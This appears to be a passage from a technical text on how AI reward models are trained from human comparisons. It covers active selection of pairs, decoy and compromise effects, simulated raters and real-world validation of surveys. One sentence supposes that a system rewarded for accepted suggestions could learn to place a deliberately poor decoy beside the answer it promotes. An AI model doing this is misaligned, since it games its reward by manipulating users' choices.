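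The developer trains a reward model on the comparisons collected so far, generates a pool of unlabelled pairs, scores them, sends the best batch to raters and repeats the process. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring pairs. If the reward depends on a single feature with weight 1, we can work out which pair each of four of these methods would choose from a pool of pairs whose options differ on that feature by 0, 1, 2.4 and 6.

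| Criterion | What it favours | Difference in the chosen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Predictions close to 50% | 0 |
| Maximum difference | The largest gap in predicted reward | 6 |
| Design matrix | The largest differences in features | 6 |
| D-optimality | Large differences in features and uncertain outcomes | 2.4 |

Maximizing entropy selects the one pair whose answer gives the model no information. A Bayesian criterion called BALD avoids this by selecting the pair whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. Suppose a rater is equally likely to like or dislike jokes, and will choose according to that taste 90% of the time. If two responses differ only in a joke, we would predict 50% for each, and the rater's choice would give us 0.53 bits of information about their taste. We would also predict 50% for two identical responses, but the rater's choice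 would give us no information.

Shen and colleagues tested the criteria on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two criteria from classical experimental design, applied to the last layer, performed best and most consistently. Letting raters compare answers to different requests also made the labels considerably more useful. These comparisons link the scores of answers across requests, though people may find it hard to compare a poem with medical advice.

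Choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random can reduce the number of labels a developer needs, but the reduction depends on the pool. In the one-feature case, if differences are spread evenly from 0 to 4, a random pair provides 0.29 units of information on average. Choosing only pairs with a difference of 2.4 would give the same precision with a third fewer labels. If differences range only from 0 to 1, as they might when one language model writes similar answers, choosing only the pairs with the largest difference would require 63% fewer labels. These calculations assume that the developer already knows the weight, so the real reductions for a single feature would be smaller. With one feature, a developer who always chose near-ties would need more labels than one who chose at random.

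Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, defend focusing on near-ties because a reward model only has to predict which answer in each pair people prefer. Suppose the plausible range for one reward gap is 0.5 to 2.5, and for another it is −0.2 to 0.4. The first range is wider, but all of it is positive, so we already know which answer is better. Zhao and Jun would work on the second. They divide the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap, then choose comparisons to make the largest ratio as small as possible. They also give a simpler method that picks one pair at a time. On real and simulated preferences, their methods produced more accurate reward models than existing methods did, and better answers when the reward model picked the best of several.

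However, asking about a near-tie is not always the best way to learn which option the person prefers. With one feature, the same weight determines the preferred answer in every pair, and Zhao and Jun's criterion reduces to maximising d² × p × (1 − p). That favours a pair with d = 2.4 over the near-tie. Asking about the near-tie helps when it involves a trade-off that no other pair tests.

Their goal also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1, raters prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, so it takes about 1,500 comparisons of that pair alone to be reasonably sure which is better. Choosing the wrong one lowers the reward by only 0.1. D-optimality is the more direct criterion for reinforcement learning, which also depends on the gaps between scores.

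### Features that change between batches

The features of a laptop bag stay the same throughout a survey, whereas a reward model's features usually change each time the developer retrains it. Shen and colleagues apply D-optimality to the latest version of the last layer, as if its features were known and final. If those features don't yet distinguish a correct date from a wrong one, two answers that differ only in the date have identical features, and D-optimality gives the pair no value. The developer might therefore never buy the label that would teach the model to check dates. Entropy would select this pair, since the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, but it would also select pairs that really are equivalent.

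With 4,096 features, the determinant is zero for any batch of fewer than 4,096 comparisons, so it can't be used to rank smaller batches. Shen and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that avoids this by adding a prior, which acts like a small amount of information about every weight. Another version adds the information from earlier labels, so that new batches focus on what those labels left uncertain.

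The bag survey could adapt after every answer, but raters usually label many pairs before the developer retrains. If the developer takes the highest-scoring pairs, the batch may contain many near-copies of the same comparison. Choosing the batch with the largest determinant discourages this. In a two-feature model, two comparisons that each give 0.44 units of information about the same feature have a determinant of zero, while two that each give that much about different features have a determinant of 0.19. But finding the best batch from a large pool would take too long, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much the determinant of the whole pool would fall without each pair, and take the pairs with the largest estimated drops. Near-copies get almost the same score, so several can still enter the batch.

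Selecting pairs can also change what a pooled reward model learns. The likelihood argument depends on the choice model being correct, and a pooled model is not correct when raters have different tastes. In the colour experiment, adding comparisons with green reversed the scores of red and blue. A method that selects near-ties will also collect many labels on questions that firmly divide raters, because a pooled model treats these as ties. More labels would not resolve the split, and the extra weight on divisive pairs could shift the scores of other answers. A developer can limit these risks by choosing some pairs at random in every batch. The developer can also set some of these random pairs aside to measure accuracy, because accuracy on pairs selected for difficulty would be misleadingly low.

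## Decoys and compromises: when the other options change the choice

The methods for choosing laptop bag questions assume that a shopper's part-worths stay the same whichever bags the researcher shows. Reward models are trained on the same assumption about raters and answers. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that this assumption can fail, because adding a product that hardly anyone chooses can make people more likely to choose one that was already there.

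In one question, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The first beer dominates the third, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The second beer doesn't dominate the third, because it costs more. The third beer is a decoy, the first is its target, and the second is the competitor.

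The researchers gave 153 business students choices like this among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, rolls of film and television sets, with two numbers describing each option. They placed the decoy below one option for some students and below the other for the rest. Adding a decoy raised the target's share in 18 of 24 cases, and the average change was 9.2 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%, but individual figures like this are rough. Only 33 to 40 students saw each decoy, so chance alone could move a single share by nearly 20 points.

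The size of the effect depended on how the decoy was worse than the target.

| Decoy in the beer question | Flaw compared with the target | Average gain for targets, all products |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | Lower quality | 13 points |
| $1.80, quality 30 | Much lower quality | 13 points |
| $2.20, quality 40 | Lower quality and higher price | 8 points |
| $2.20, quality 50 | Higher price | 4 points |

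A low-quality decoy widens the range of quality, which could make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller. But then a decoy rated 30 should have helped the target more than one rated 40, and it didn't. People may instead compare the options two at a time and count wins, which favours the target because it easily beats the decoy.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The targets' share was 53%, compared with 56% when decoys had been present. Huber and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because students repeated their earlier choices.

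### Why random utility models cannot fit the decoy effect

Random utility models satisfy regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Suppose two beers, a target and a competitor, each get 50% of the choices. If adding a decoy changes the shares to 58% for the target, 40% for the competitor and 2% for the decoy, the target's increase violates regularity.

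In a random utility model, a person picks the target from the three beers only if

U(target) > U(competitor) and U(target) > U(decoy)

Anyone who meets both conditions also meets the first, so they would have picked the target from the original pair. The target's share can therefore stay at 50% or fall, but it can't rise to 58%. This holds for any noise distribution, even if similar options share some of the noise. It also holds for each person in a mixed logit, and therefore for the average over people. Mixed logit can't produce these shares, even though it can approximate any random utility model, because no random utility model can produce them.

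A multinomial logit fitted to the three shares would give the target a utility ln(0.58 / 0.40), or 0.37, higher than the competitor's. It would then predict that 59% of people prefer the target when only those two beers are on offer, but the true figure is 50%.

The red bus took most of its riders from the blue bus, the option it resembled. Researchers call this the similarity effect, and mixed logit can reproduce it. A decoy has the opposite effect, increasing its target's share of choices even though it resembles the target more than the competitor.

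Researchers often call the decoy effect the attraction effect. Castillo points out that this name covers two different effects, only one of which violates regularity. To test regularity, a researcher has to compare the target's share of all choices with and without the decoy, because the target can gain on the competitor while losing share overall. This would have happened if the shares had gone from 50% each to 42% for the competitor, 48% for the target and 10% for the decoy. A random utility model could fit those figures if four-fifths of the people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the competitor.

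### The option in the middle

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argued that people who are unsure how much each attribute matters tend to choose the option they can best justify. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, because the target is plainly better than the decoy. A middle option can also be easy to justify, because it does fairly well on both attributes. Simonson therefore predicted a compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes.

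In the main test, 372 marketing students chose among apartments, calculators, calculator batteries, mouthwashes and television sets. An option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was the compromise, and 9 of 11 differences were statistically significant.

The table shows the results for television sets. One group chose from the two middle sets and an expensive one, and another group chose from the same two and a cheap one. The shares for the most expensive and cheapest sets are 100% minus the two published shares for their group.

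| Television set | Share with the $503 set on offer | Share with the $146 set on offer |
|---|---|---|
| $503, picture quality 100 | 26% | not offered |
| $350, picture quality 85 | 51% | 43% |
| $299, picture quality 80 | 23% | 48% |
| $146, picture quality 65 | not offered | 9% |

In the first group, more than twice as many people chose the $350 set as the $299 set. In the second, slightly more chose the $299 set. Plain logit can't fit this result, because it keeps the odds between the two sets constant. But the result doesn't violate regularity. The first group's choices imply that at least 51% of people prefer the $350 set to the $299 one, and the second group's imply that at least 48% have the opposite preference. These figures add up to 99%, so both can be true.

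A random utility model could therefore fit the table, but only if buyers had odd tastes. Almost everyone who chose the $503 set would have to prefer the $299 set to the $350 one, so for the people most willing to pay for picture quality, the second choice would be the set with the worst picture.

A mixed logit with a price weight and a quality weight for each person can't fit the table at all. The four sets lie on a straight line, with each extra point of quality costing $10.20. If moving from the $299 set to the $350 set changes someone's utility by s, moving on to the $503 set changes it by another 3s. The probability of choosing the $350 set is then

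1 / (1 + exp(−s) + exp(3s))

which never exceeds 36%, whatever the value of s. No mixture of such people could give the $350 set 51% of the choices.

Simonson also described a third calculator battery that the students could not choose. The two available batteries lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and carried no risk, 66% of students chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours and carried a 6% risk, only 40% did. The available options were the same both times, so any model in which utility depends only on the option itself predicts the same shares. The questionnaire had already told the students the range of values across all brands, which makes it less likely that the unavailable battery changed their choices by teaching them about the market.

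### Decoys without numbers

In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the decoy effect may be limited to experiments that describe every attribute with a number. To test this, they offered the same choices in two formats. In one study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. Some read the probabilities as percentages, while others saw them as shaded areas of a wheel. In another study, they presented the picture quality of televisions as either a rating or a photograph.

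| Choice | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, first study | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, second study | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The fall in the last row was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the television study with about 4,000 people, they again found a decoy effect with ratings but no significant change with photographs.

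Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant decoy effect in 4 of 5 comparisons that used only numbers and in 2 of 5 that combined numbers with pictures or words. In the other 27 comparisons, people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or judged some attribute from words alone. None of these produced a significant decoy effect, and in one the decoy significantly reduced the target's share.

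Frederick and colleagues also tried to reproduce a well-known example involving magazine subscriptions. In the original experiment, 43% of MBA students chose a combined print and web subscription over a cheaper web-only one. When the options also included a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one, 72% chose the combined one. Frederick and colleagues put the same choice to 256 people at a picnic, and the combined subscription's share was 26% without the print-only option and 23% with it.

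Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 product classes, and found only 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than they would have expected from their studies' statistical power. Describing the options with pictures or meaningful words substantially weakened the effect.

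Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the effect depends on conditions. For example, people have to notice that the target dominates the decoy, and must not already have a strong preference between the other two options. If the decoy is a photograph of a slightly worse hotel room, people may not notice that it is dominated. But Trendl and colleagues met the conditions in a 2021 test with films and found no effect.

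The two sides disagree partly because they have different purposes. One clear violation of regularity is enough to show that random utility models can't describe all choices, but a shop or an AI developer needs to know how large the effect usually is. Evidence from real purchases suggests it is small. Devine and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million purchases of wine in UK grocery stores, comparing stores that stocked different ranges. The presence of a dominated wine shifted preference by roughly 1% towards the wine that dominated it, and frequent shoppers were less susceptible.

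In laboratory experiments, decoys, compromises and similar options still reliably change one option's share relative to another's, according to *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Such a change need not violate regularity, as in the 42%, 48% and 10% split.

The decoy effect may depend on whether people perceive an attribute as an amount, rather than on whether they see a number. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* separates visual attributes that have a natural scale, such as the volume of a bottle, from those that don't, such as colour. AI answers have both kinds. A rater can see at a glance that one answer is twice as long as another, but tone has no such scale.

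### Language models in place of people

Researchers often use language models as simulated raters, so it matters whether these models respond to context as people do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the decoy and compromise effects on people and on their "digital twins". Each twin was a language model, usually GPT-4.1, whose prompt contained one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Only the people showed a decoy effect. Neither group showed the compromise effect that Simonson had found.

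Peng and colleagues describe the twins as too rational, though this was not true in every experiment. In a famous organ donation scenario, a default option strongly influenced the twins but not the people. In a new scenario about green energy, the default influenced the people but not the twins. The researchers suspect that language models reproduce published findings when they recognise an experiment from their training data.

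A developer who used simulated raters to check for decoy effects could therefore miss an effect that real raters would show. The developer could also find an effect that is weaker or absent in real raters. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight older language models play a game that people had already played. The player chose a basket of prizes and could pay to look inside the baskets first. In half the games, the player could accept a default basket instead. The default raised people's average winnings from 161 points to 175, and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180. Four of the eight models had exactly the same average as one another when offered the default, which suggests that they accepted it every time. This worked well because the default was usually a good basket, but an AI judge that accepted any suggested answer so readily would be a poor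 substitute for a careful rater.

### What a rater sees besides two answers

A standard comparison offers only two answers, but other answers could still act as decoys. Simonson's students responded to a battery they could not choose, and raters also see answers outside the current pair. They may have just judged other pairs, and a long conversation contains the model's earlier replies. In PRISM's opening turns, each person scored up to four answers shown together. People who pick from a list of suggested replies can also see decoys, because a language model can easily write a good reply and a slightly worse version of it.

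Most of these answers are prose, which resembles the conditions where Frederick and colleagues found no effect. However, some ways of collecting judgements add numbers. In another television study, 1,945 people saw photographs showing the picture quality and also rated it. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% when people rated the pictures before choosing, but had no significant effect when they rated them afterwards. A similar study with gambles found no decoy effect in either order. A developer who has raters score each answer for accuracy and clarity before choosing a favourite may be making decoy effects more likely. Asking for the overall choice first would be safer.

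Asking raters to explain their choices could have a similar effect. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justifications, and he promised the others confidentiality. In the beer and car questions, he moved the decoy from below one option to below the other. On average, this changed an option's share by 24 points among students promised confidentiality and by 41 points among those who might have to justify their choices. Expecting to justify a choice did not significantly strengthen the compromise effect, although it had in a smaller pilot.

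A developer could measure decoy effects by showing some raters answers A and B, and others the same two answers plus a worse version of A. If A's share starts near 50%, the test needs roughly 500 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point rise, and about 39,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point rise. A developer who can't run the larger test could still rule out effects as large as those in the original experiments.

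When raters see only two answers at a time, there is no third answer to act as a decoy. But a clearly worse answer can still distort a pooled reward model, as green did in the colour experiment, even when no rater's choices depend on the context.

### One answer or two

Seeing two answers side by side can change how a rater judges each one, and users usually read only one. Suppose two answers explain how to take a medicine. One is warm and easy to read. The other is drier but mentions a dangerous interaction with a common painkiller. A rater who reads only the warm answer may give it 80 out of 100, because nothing in it suggests an omission. Another who reads only the dry answer may give it 70. A rater who sees both notices that the warm answer leaves out the interaction and prefers the dry one.

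Here the side-by-side judgement is more useful, because the second answer gives the rater information that matters. But the comparison can also draw attention to differences that don't matter. If only one answer has headings, the rater may treat that as important, although a user who saw either answer alone might never think about headings.

Scoring answers one at a time avoids this influence but brings back the differences between harsh and generous raters, which cancel out in a comparison. Raters can also judge an answer against the previous one, so an average answer may score higher after a bad one. PRISM's method lies between single scoring and comparison, since raters gave each answer its own score while seeing the others.

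A developer could have raters compare answers side by side for accuracy and completeness, where seeing another answer helps people notice mistakes, and judge answers one at a time for tone and formatting. To check whether the method matters, the developer could have one group of raters compare two answers and another group score the same answers separately. If one answer scores higher alone but loses the direct comparison, reward models trained on the two kinds of judgement will rank the answers differently.

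### A score that depends on the choice set

One way to handle context effects is to add them to the choice model. Simonson did this with a logit in which an option gets extra utility for dominating another option:

V(option in this set) = 0.82 × U + 1.17 × D + 0.44 × D × J

U is the option's utility, calculated from its attributes and how important each student said they were. D is 1 if the option dominates another one in the set and 0 otherwise. J is 1 for students who expected to justify their choices and 0 for the rest.

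When two options have the same U and neither dominates a decoy, people choose each half the time. If one of them does dominate a decoy, its odds against the other rise to exp(1.17), about 3.2 to 1, so it gets 76% of the choices between them. For students who expected to justify their choices, the odds are 5 to 1 and the share is 83%. A separate model for the compromise effect gives the middle option an extra 0.63, which multiplies its odds by 1.9. U still had a significant effect in both models, so the students' earlier statements about what mattered to them helped predict their choices.

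This model can violate regularity because adding an option can raise the utility of another one. The drawback is that an option no longer has a single utility, which reinforcement learning needs for each answer. Suppose answer A has a utility of 0 and answer B has a utility of 0.5, both already multiplied by 0.82. B is ahead when the two appear alone, but adding a worse version of A raises A's utility to 1.17, which puts A ahead.

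The developer could drop the terms for dominance and train on the rest. That is reasonable if decoys merely distract people, but people may also learn from them. Someone who doesn't know what a quality rating of 50 means can tell from the third beer that it is a good rating for $1.80. The choice data don't show whether the decoy misled people or informed them.

Keeping the extra terms could be worse, because a system rewarded whenever a user accepted one of its three suggestions could learn to put a deliberately poor suggestion beside the one it was promoting.

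Simonson could define dominance from two numbers, but a developer would have to learn how the context affects text. For pairs, a general version is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B))

where c(A, B) is an adjustment for that particular pair, and c(B, A) is its negative. This formula can reproduce any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. But r then loses its meaning. The developer could add 1 to r(A), subtract 1 from every adjustment c(A, ·) and make the same predictions. Unless the developer restricts the adjustments, for example by penalising large ones, the data can't identify a reward.

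That leaves the probability that one answer beats another. A developer can train a language model to win such comparisons, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues did using the model's own answers as opponents, but the result depends on which opponents are chosen.

### Preferences formed during the task

Because of context effects, many researchers think that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. On this view, a rater may have no settled opinion about how much brevity is worth until they have to choose between two particular answers. The order of the questions, the other options and the need to give reasons can all affect the opinion they form. More comparisons would then give a more precise estimate of how people respond to that format, but would not uncover a fixed set of weights.

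The experiments support only a moderate version of this view. Rating the pictures first changed how people responded to a decoy television, and an unavailable battery changed which of the available batteries people preferred. But when the students in Huber and colleagues' study chose again two weeks later, they made the same choice between target and competitor about 80% of the time, though some of that consistency may come from memory. A rater who is nearly indifferent between two answers is easier to influence than one who sees a serious error in one of them.

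Preferences can also change during a survey. *Dynamic models incorporating individual heterogeneity* (2005) notes that earlier research found such changes during repeated questioning, from learning, fatigue and boredom. The paper extends hierarchical Bayes so that part-worths can follow a trend over the questionnaire, with each person varying around it. Its tests used simulated answers, so they show how to estimate drift but not how much to expect from real people.

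Suppose a rater's weight on brevity rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 during a long session because reading becomes tiring. If the first half of the session is about medicine and the second half is about poetry, the weight averages 0.75 for medicine and 1.25 for poetry. A reward model fitted to these choices would predict that people care more about brevity in poetry than in medicine, even though the difference came from the rater's fatigue.

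The 2005 paper recommends a counterbalanced design when tastes drift. Here, half the raters would start with poetry, which would bring the average weight to 1.0 for both subjects. This would remove the false difference between medicine and poetry, but the weight would still be twice its starting value. A user who asks one question is probably more like a fresh rater than a tired one. If the developer records each comparison's position in the session, the model can estimate the trend and use the weight from the start of the session.

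## Survey choices checked against meals and votes

A model can predict people's survey answers accurately and still predict their behaviour outside the survey poorly, so conjoint researchers use two kinds of test. A model has internal validity if it predicts survey answers it was not fitted to, and external validity if it predicts real behaviour. (In most other fields, internal validity means that an experiment supports a causal conclusion.) Huber and Train's test on the electricity data was internal, because the final choice they predicted was hypothetical, like the earlier ones. The BART forecast and the laptop bag test were external.

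Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is an internal test. Suppose raters pick a confident answer over a cautious one 80% of the time, but users who had to act on the answers would pick the confident one only 40% of the time. A reward model that always favours the confident answer would predict 80% of the held-out comparisons correctly but only 40% of the users' choices. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the problem.

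### Dinner at stake

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran an external test in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime, asking diners conjoint questions about dinner specials. Some answered hypothetically, as in an ordinary survey. Others knew that the researchers would pick one of their answers at random and that they would have to buy the meal they had chosen. This method, called incentive alignment, gave diners a reason to answer every question truthfully, since any answer could be the one that counted.

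The researchers then used the answers to predict which meal each person would choose when the choice was real. They predicted 48% of these choices correctly from answers that could have consequences, and 26% from hypothetical answers. In a second study, with snacks, answers with consequences also gave better predictions.

The difference has two possible causes. Diners with nothing at stake may have answered more carelessly, which would make their answers noisier, but enough answers would still point to the right meal. Doubling the noise roughly quadruples the number of close comparisons needed to estimate the weights with the same relative precision. Alternatively, diners may have chosen meals they liked the idea of ordering, in which case more questions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong tastes. The two percentages can't show how much each cause contributed.

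### Votes on new citizens

From 1970 to 2003, many Swiss municipalities held referendums on which immigrants could become citizens. According to MIT News, earlier research by Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40% less likely to succeed than otherwise similar applicants. The votes show how much each applicant characteristic mattered in real decisions.

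In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked people in Switzerland to judge hypothetical applicants and compared the results with this record. Some respondents read vignettes (short written descriptions), while others saw conjoint tables listing each applicant's characteristics. Some judged one applicant at a time, and others saw two side by side.

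The paired conjoint table came closest to the referendums. Its estimates of each characteristic's effect were, on average, within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. A student sample's answers matched the referendums less well.

The match was closer than we might have expected, because people can express a prejudice in a secret ballot that they would hide from a researcher. The paired table may have helped, since two applicants usually differ in several ways and a respondent can reject one without revealing why. The survey was also unusually close to the real task. Swiss voters, too, judged applicants mainly from a short written description, and neither voters nor respondents had to pay for their choice, so they had less at stake than a diner ordering a meal.

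The result is encouraging for reward models, which also learn from paired comparisons. The students' results suggest that it matters who makes the comparisons. A developer who hires raters unlike the eventual users could learn the raters' trade-offs accurately and still get the users' trade-offs wrong.

### How much people overstate what they would pay

Most research on hypothetical bias compares the price people say they would pay with the price they actually pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies of products and services that people buy for themselves. Each study measured both prices for the same item. The researchers usually measured the real price with an auction or lottery in which participants had to pay.

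On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 25%. They understated it in only 16 of the 115 comparisons. The table shows the overstatement that Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts in different situations. Researchers can ask people directly for a price or infer it from their choices, as in conjoint analysis.

| Situation | Asked directly | Inferred from choices |
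|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods | 9% | 19% |
| Everyday goods, students only | −2% | 7% |
| Specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to choose | 28% | 40% |

The gap was also about 9 percentage points larger when the same people gave both prices than when different people did. It grew slightly with the product's price, though the evidence for this was weak. New products did not have a significantly larger gap than established ones.

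The larger bias for conjoint-type methods contradicts marketing textbooks, which recommend these methods because they resemble shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people may make their first choice almost at random and then try to stay consistent with it. If so, a conjoint survey could have high internal validity because people repeat their own arbitrary decisions. People may also notice which product is cheaper without considering whether they would pay either price. The difference between methods is less certain than the overall average, because only 30 of the 115 comparisons used conjoint-type methods, and those studies may have differed in other ways.

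Students look more accurate here than in the Swiss study, perhaps because they predict their own behaviour well and other people's badly. Schmidt and Bijmolt's figures compare students' stated prices with prices students paid, while the Swiss study compared students' answers with the votes of the general public.

Other reviews report much larger gaps. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covers contingent valuation, in which people state what they would pay for something, such as a health service or the protection of a forest. Across 159 comparisons in 50 papers, the hypothetical amount was on average 3.2 times the actual one. Ben-Akiva and colleagues point out that contingent valuation researchers usually can't check their results against a market, and that the method lacks the varied questions conjoint researchers use to test whether answers are consistent.

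Part of the difference between 21% and 3.2 times may come from how researchers average the results. Suppose five studies find that people say they would pay 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9 times what they actually pay. The ordinary average is 2.7, although four of the five ratios are no higher than 1.3. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which would give 1.7 here. They also excluded two extreme results, including one in which people said they would pay $109 on average but paid $12. Excluding the 9 from the example would bring both kinds of average down to about 1.15.

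### Overstated prices and wrong trade-offs

An overstated price doesn't necessarily mean that people have misreported which features they prefer. In a conjoint survey, the most a person would pay for a product is

(utility of the product before price − utility of buying nothing) / utility lost per dollar

Suppose a bag is worth 6 units more to a person than no bag, and each dollar is worth 0.1 units, so the person would pay up to $60. The survey price would be $75 if the person answered the survey as though a dollar were worth only 0.08 units, or if they undervalued having no bag by 1.5 units. In both cases the survey price is 25% too high, but the value of a handle relative to a logo is still correct.

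A reward model ranks answers that usually have no price, so errors like these matter less than errors in the trade-offs between features. Suppose users give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1. Answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B on accuracy, and B scores 1.5 points higher on brevity. The table shows what a reward model would learn from raters with three kinds of error.

| Raters' error | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | A's lead | Predicted preference for A |
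|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Overrate every answer equally | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Choose with twice the noise | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 56% |
| Pay too little attention to accuracy | 1.2 | 1 | −0.3 | 43% |

Only the last error reverses the ranking. Overrating every answer has no effect on comparisons, although it would matter if raters could reject every answer. Extra noise shrinks all gaps between scores by the same factor, which a developer can offset by lowering the drift penalty.

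The average overstatement of 21% is therefore a poor guide to how often a reward model ranks answers wrongly. Raters could state prices that are right on average and still undervalue accuracy relative to style. The Swiss study is more relevant because it tested the effects of individual characteristics and found that a well-designed survey can get them nearly right.

### Making answers count

The restaurant could make answers count because it could serve any meal in the survey. A company testing a new product may have only one working version. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, designed a method for this situation and tested it with packages built around an iPod. It works as follows:

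1. The participant answers ordinary conjoint questions, knowing that the answers will determine whether they buy a real package.
2. The researcher uses the answers to estimate the most that this person would pay for the package.
3. The researcher draws a price at random.
4. If the price is no higher than the estimate, the participant buys the package at the random price. Otherwise, there is no sale.

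Suppose the package is worth $150 to someone. If exaggerated answers lead to an estimate of $200 and the random price is $180, they must pay $30 more than the package is worth to them. If understated answers lead to an estimate of $100 and the random price is $120, they miss a purchase that would have left them $30 better off. The estimate determines whether they buy but not the price, so they can't gain by distorting it. Ding found that this method predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint survey.

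The method requires the researcher to put a value on money, and participants can find it hard to understand. When a product has several real versions, *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* proposes using a person's answers to infer how they would rank those versions, then using the ranking to determine which one they can receive. This approach also predicted choices substantially better than hypothetical questions did.

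PRISM gave its raters a small incentive of this kind, because each conversation continued with the model whose first answer the rater had scored highest. A rater who cared about the topic had a reason to score honestly. A developer could strengthen the incentive by letting raters bring their own tasks and giving them an assistant trained on their choices. Paying raters for agreeing with one another would create a different incentive, since a rater who expects others to prefer long answers would earn more by choosing them too.

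Incentives can't supply knowledge that a rater lacks. Someone who can't tell which of two medical answers is correct might spend longer checking if the choice has consequences, but the consequences alone won't enable them to tell.

### Combining a survey with purchases

Researchers can also correct a survey with data on what people bought. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) applies this method to cars that run on electricity, natural gas or methanol. In a survey that began in 1993, 4,656 California households each chose among six hypothetical vehicles. The six covered three fuels, with two body types for each, and differed in price, range, running cost, pollution and other features. One electric vehicle cost $21,000, could travel 80 miles and took eight hours to charge at home. About 15 months later,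 the researchers asked a sample of households what they had bought since, and obtained complete data on 607 purchases.

The survey and the purchases gave very different values for body types. The table shows how much more or less a household of one or two people with an income of $38,000 would pay for each type than for an otherwise identical midsize or large car.

| Body type | Value in the survey | Value in purchases |
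|---|---|---|
| Sport utility vehicle | +$17,400 | +$4,500 |
| Sports car | +$18,400 | −$8,500 |
| Truck | −$19,900 | −$4,600 |
| Van | −$22,900 | −$4,100 |

Of the four values from purchases, only the one for sports cars is clearly different from zero. Brownstone and colleagues suggest that people are tempted to choose a sports car when they don't have to pay for it. The survey also showed sports cars to many households that had not planned to buy one, and offered them only five alternatives.

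But taken at face value, the purchases implied that buyers preferred cars that polluted more. Older cars pollute more because emission rules have become stricter, so the model could not separate the effect of pollution from that of age. Range, acceleration and top speed also tended to vary together, which made their separate effects very uncertain. The purchases contained no information about electric cars, because hardly anyone could buy one.

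A joint model combines the strengths of both sources. In simplified form, it is

U(purchase) = β·x + c(purchase) + noise

U(survey) = s × (β·x + c(survey)) + noise

Here x contains the features found in both datasets, such as price and running cost, and β contains their weights, which are the same in both equations. The constants c cover body types and can differ between the equations. The number s is the scale of the survey choices relative to the purchases. The researchers estimate β, c and s together by maximising the sum of the two log-likelihoods.

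The shared features make it possible to estimate s. When Brownstone and colleagues fitted a plain logit to each dataset separately, the survey weights were 55% of the purchase weights for price and 39% for running cost. If households made the same trade-offs in both settings but chose less consistently in the survey, the two percentages should differ only by chance. The joint model's estimate of s is 0.45, so the noise was about 2.2 times as large in the survey as in the purchases.

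The researchers also tested which weights could be the same in both datasets. The weights on price, running cost, range, acceleration and top speed could be, but not those on pollution or body type. The shared weights are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the purchase data were too imprecise to show a difference from the survey on some of them.

They then forecast the market shares of 37 types of new vehicle in 1998. They used the constants from purchases for body types, and the survey for pollution, fuel type and the availability of charging or refuelling stations. The table shows their total forecast for each of four groups of vehicles, some of which overlap.

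| Model | All non-petrol vehicles | Electric | Sports cars | Sport utility vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only, plain logit | 20% | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| Survey only, mixed logit | 42% | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Joint, plain logit | 6% | 0.6% | 5% | 10% |
| Joint, mixed logit | 18% | 7% | 6% | 9% |

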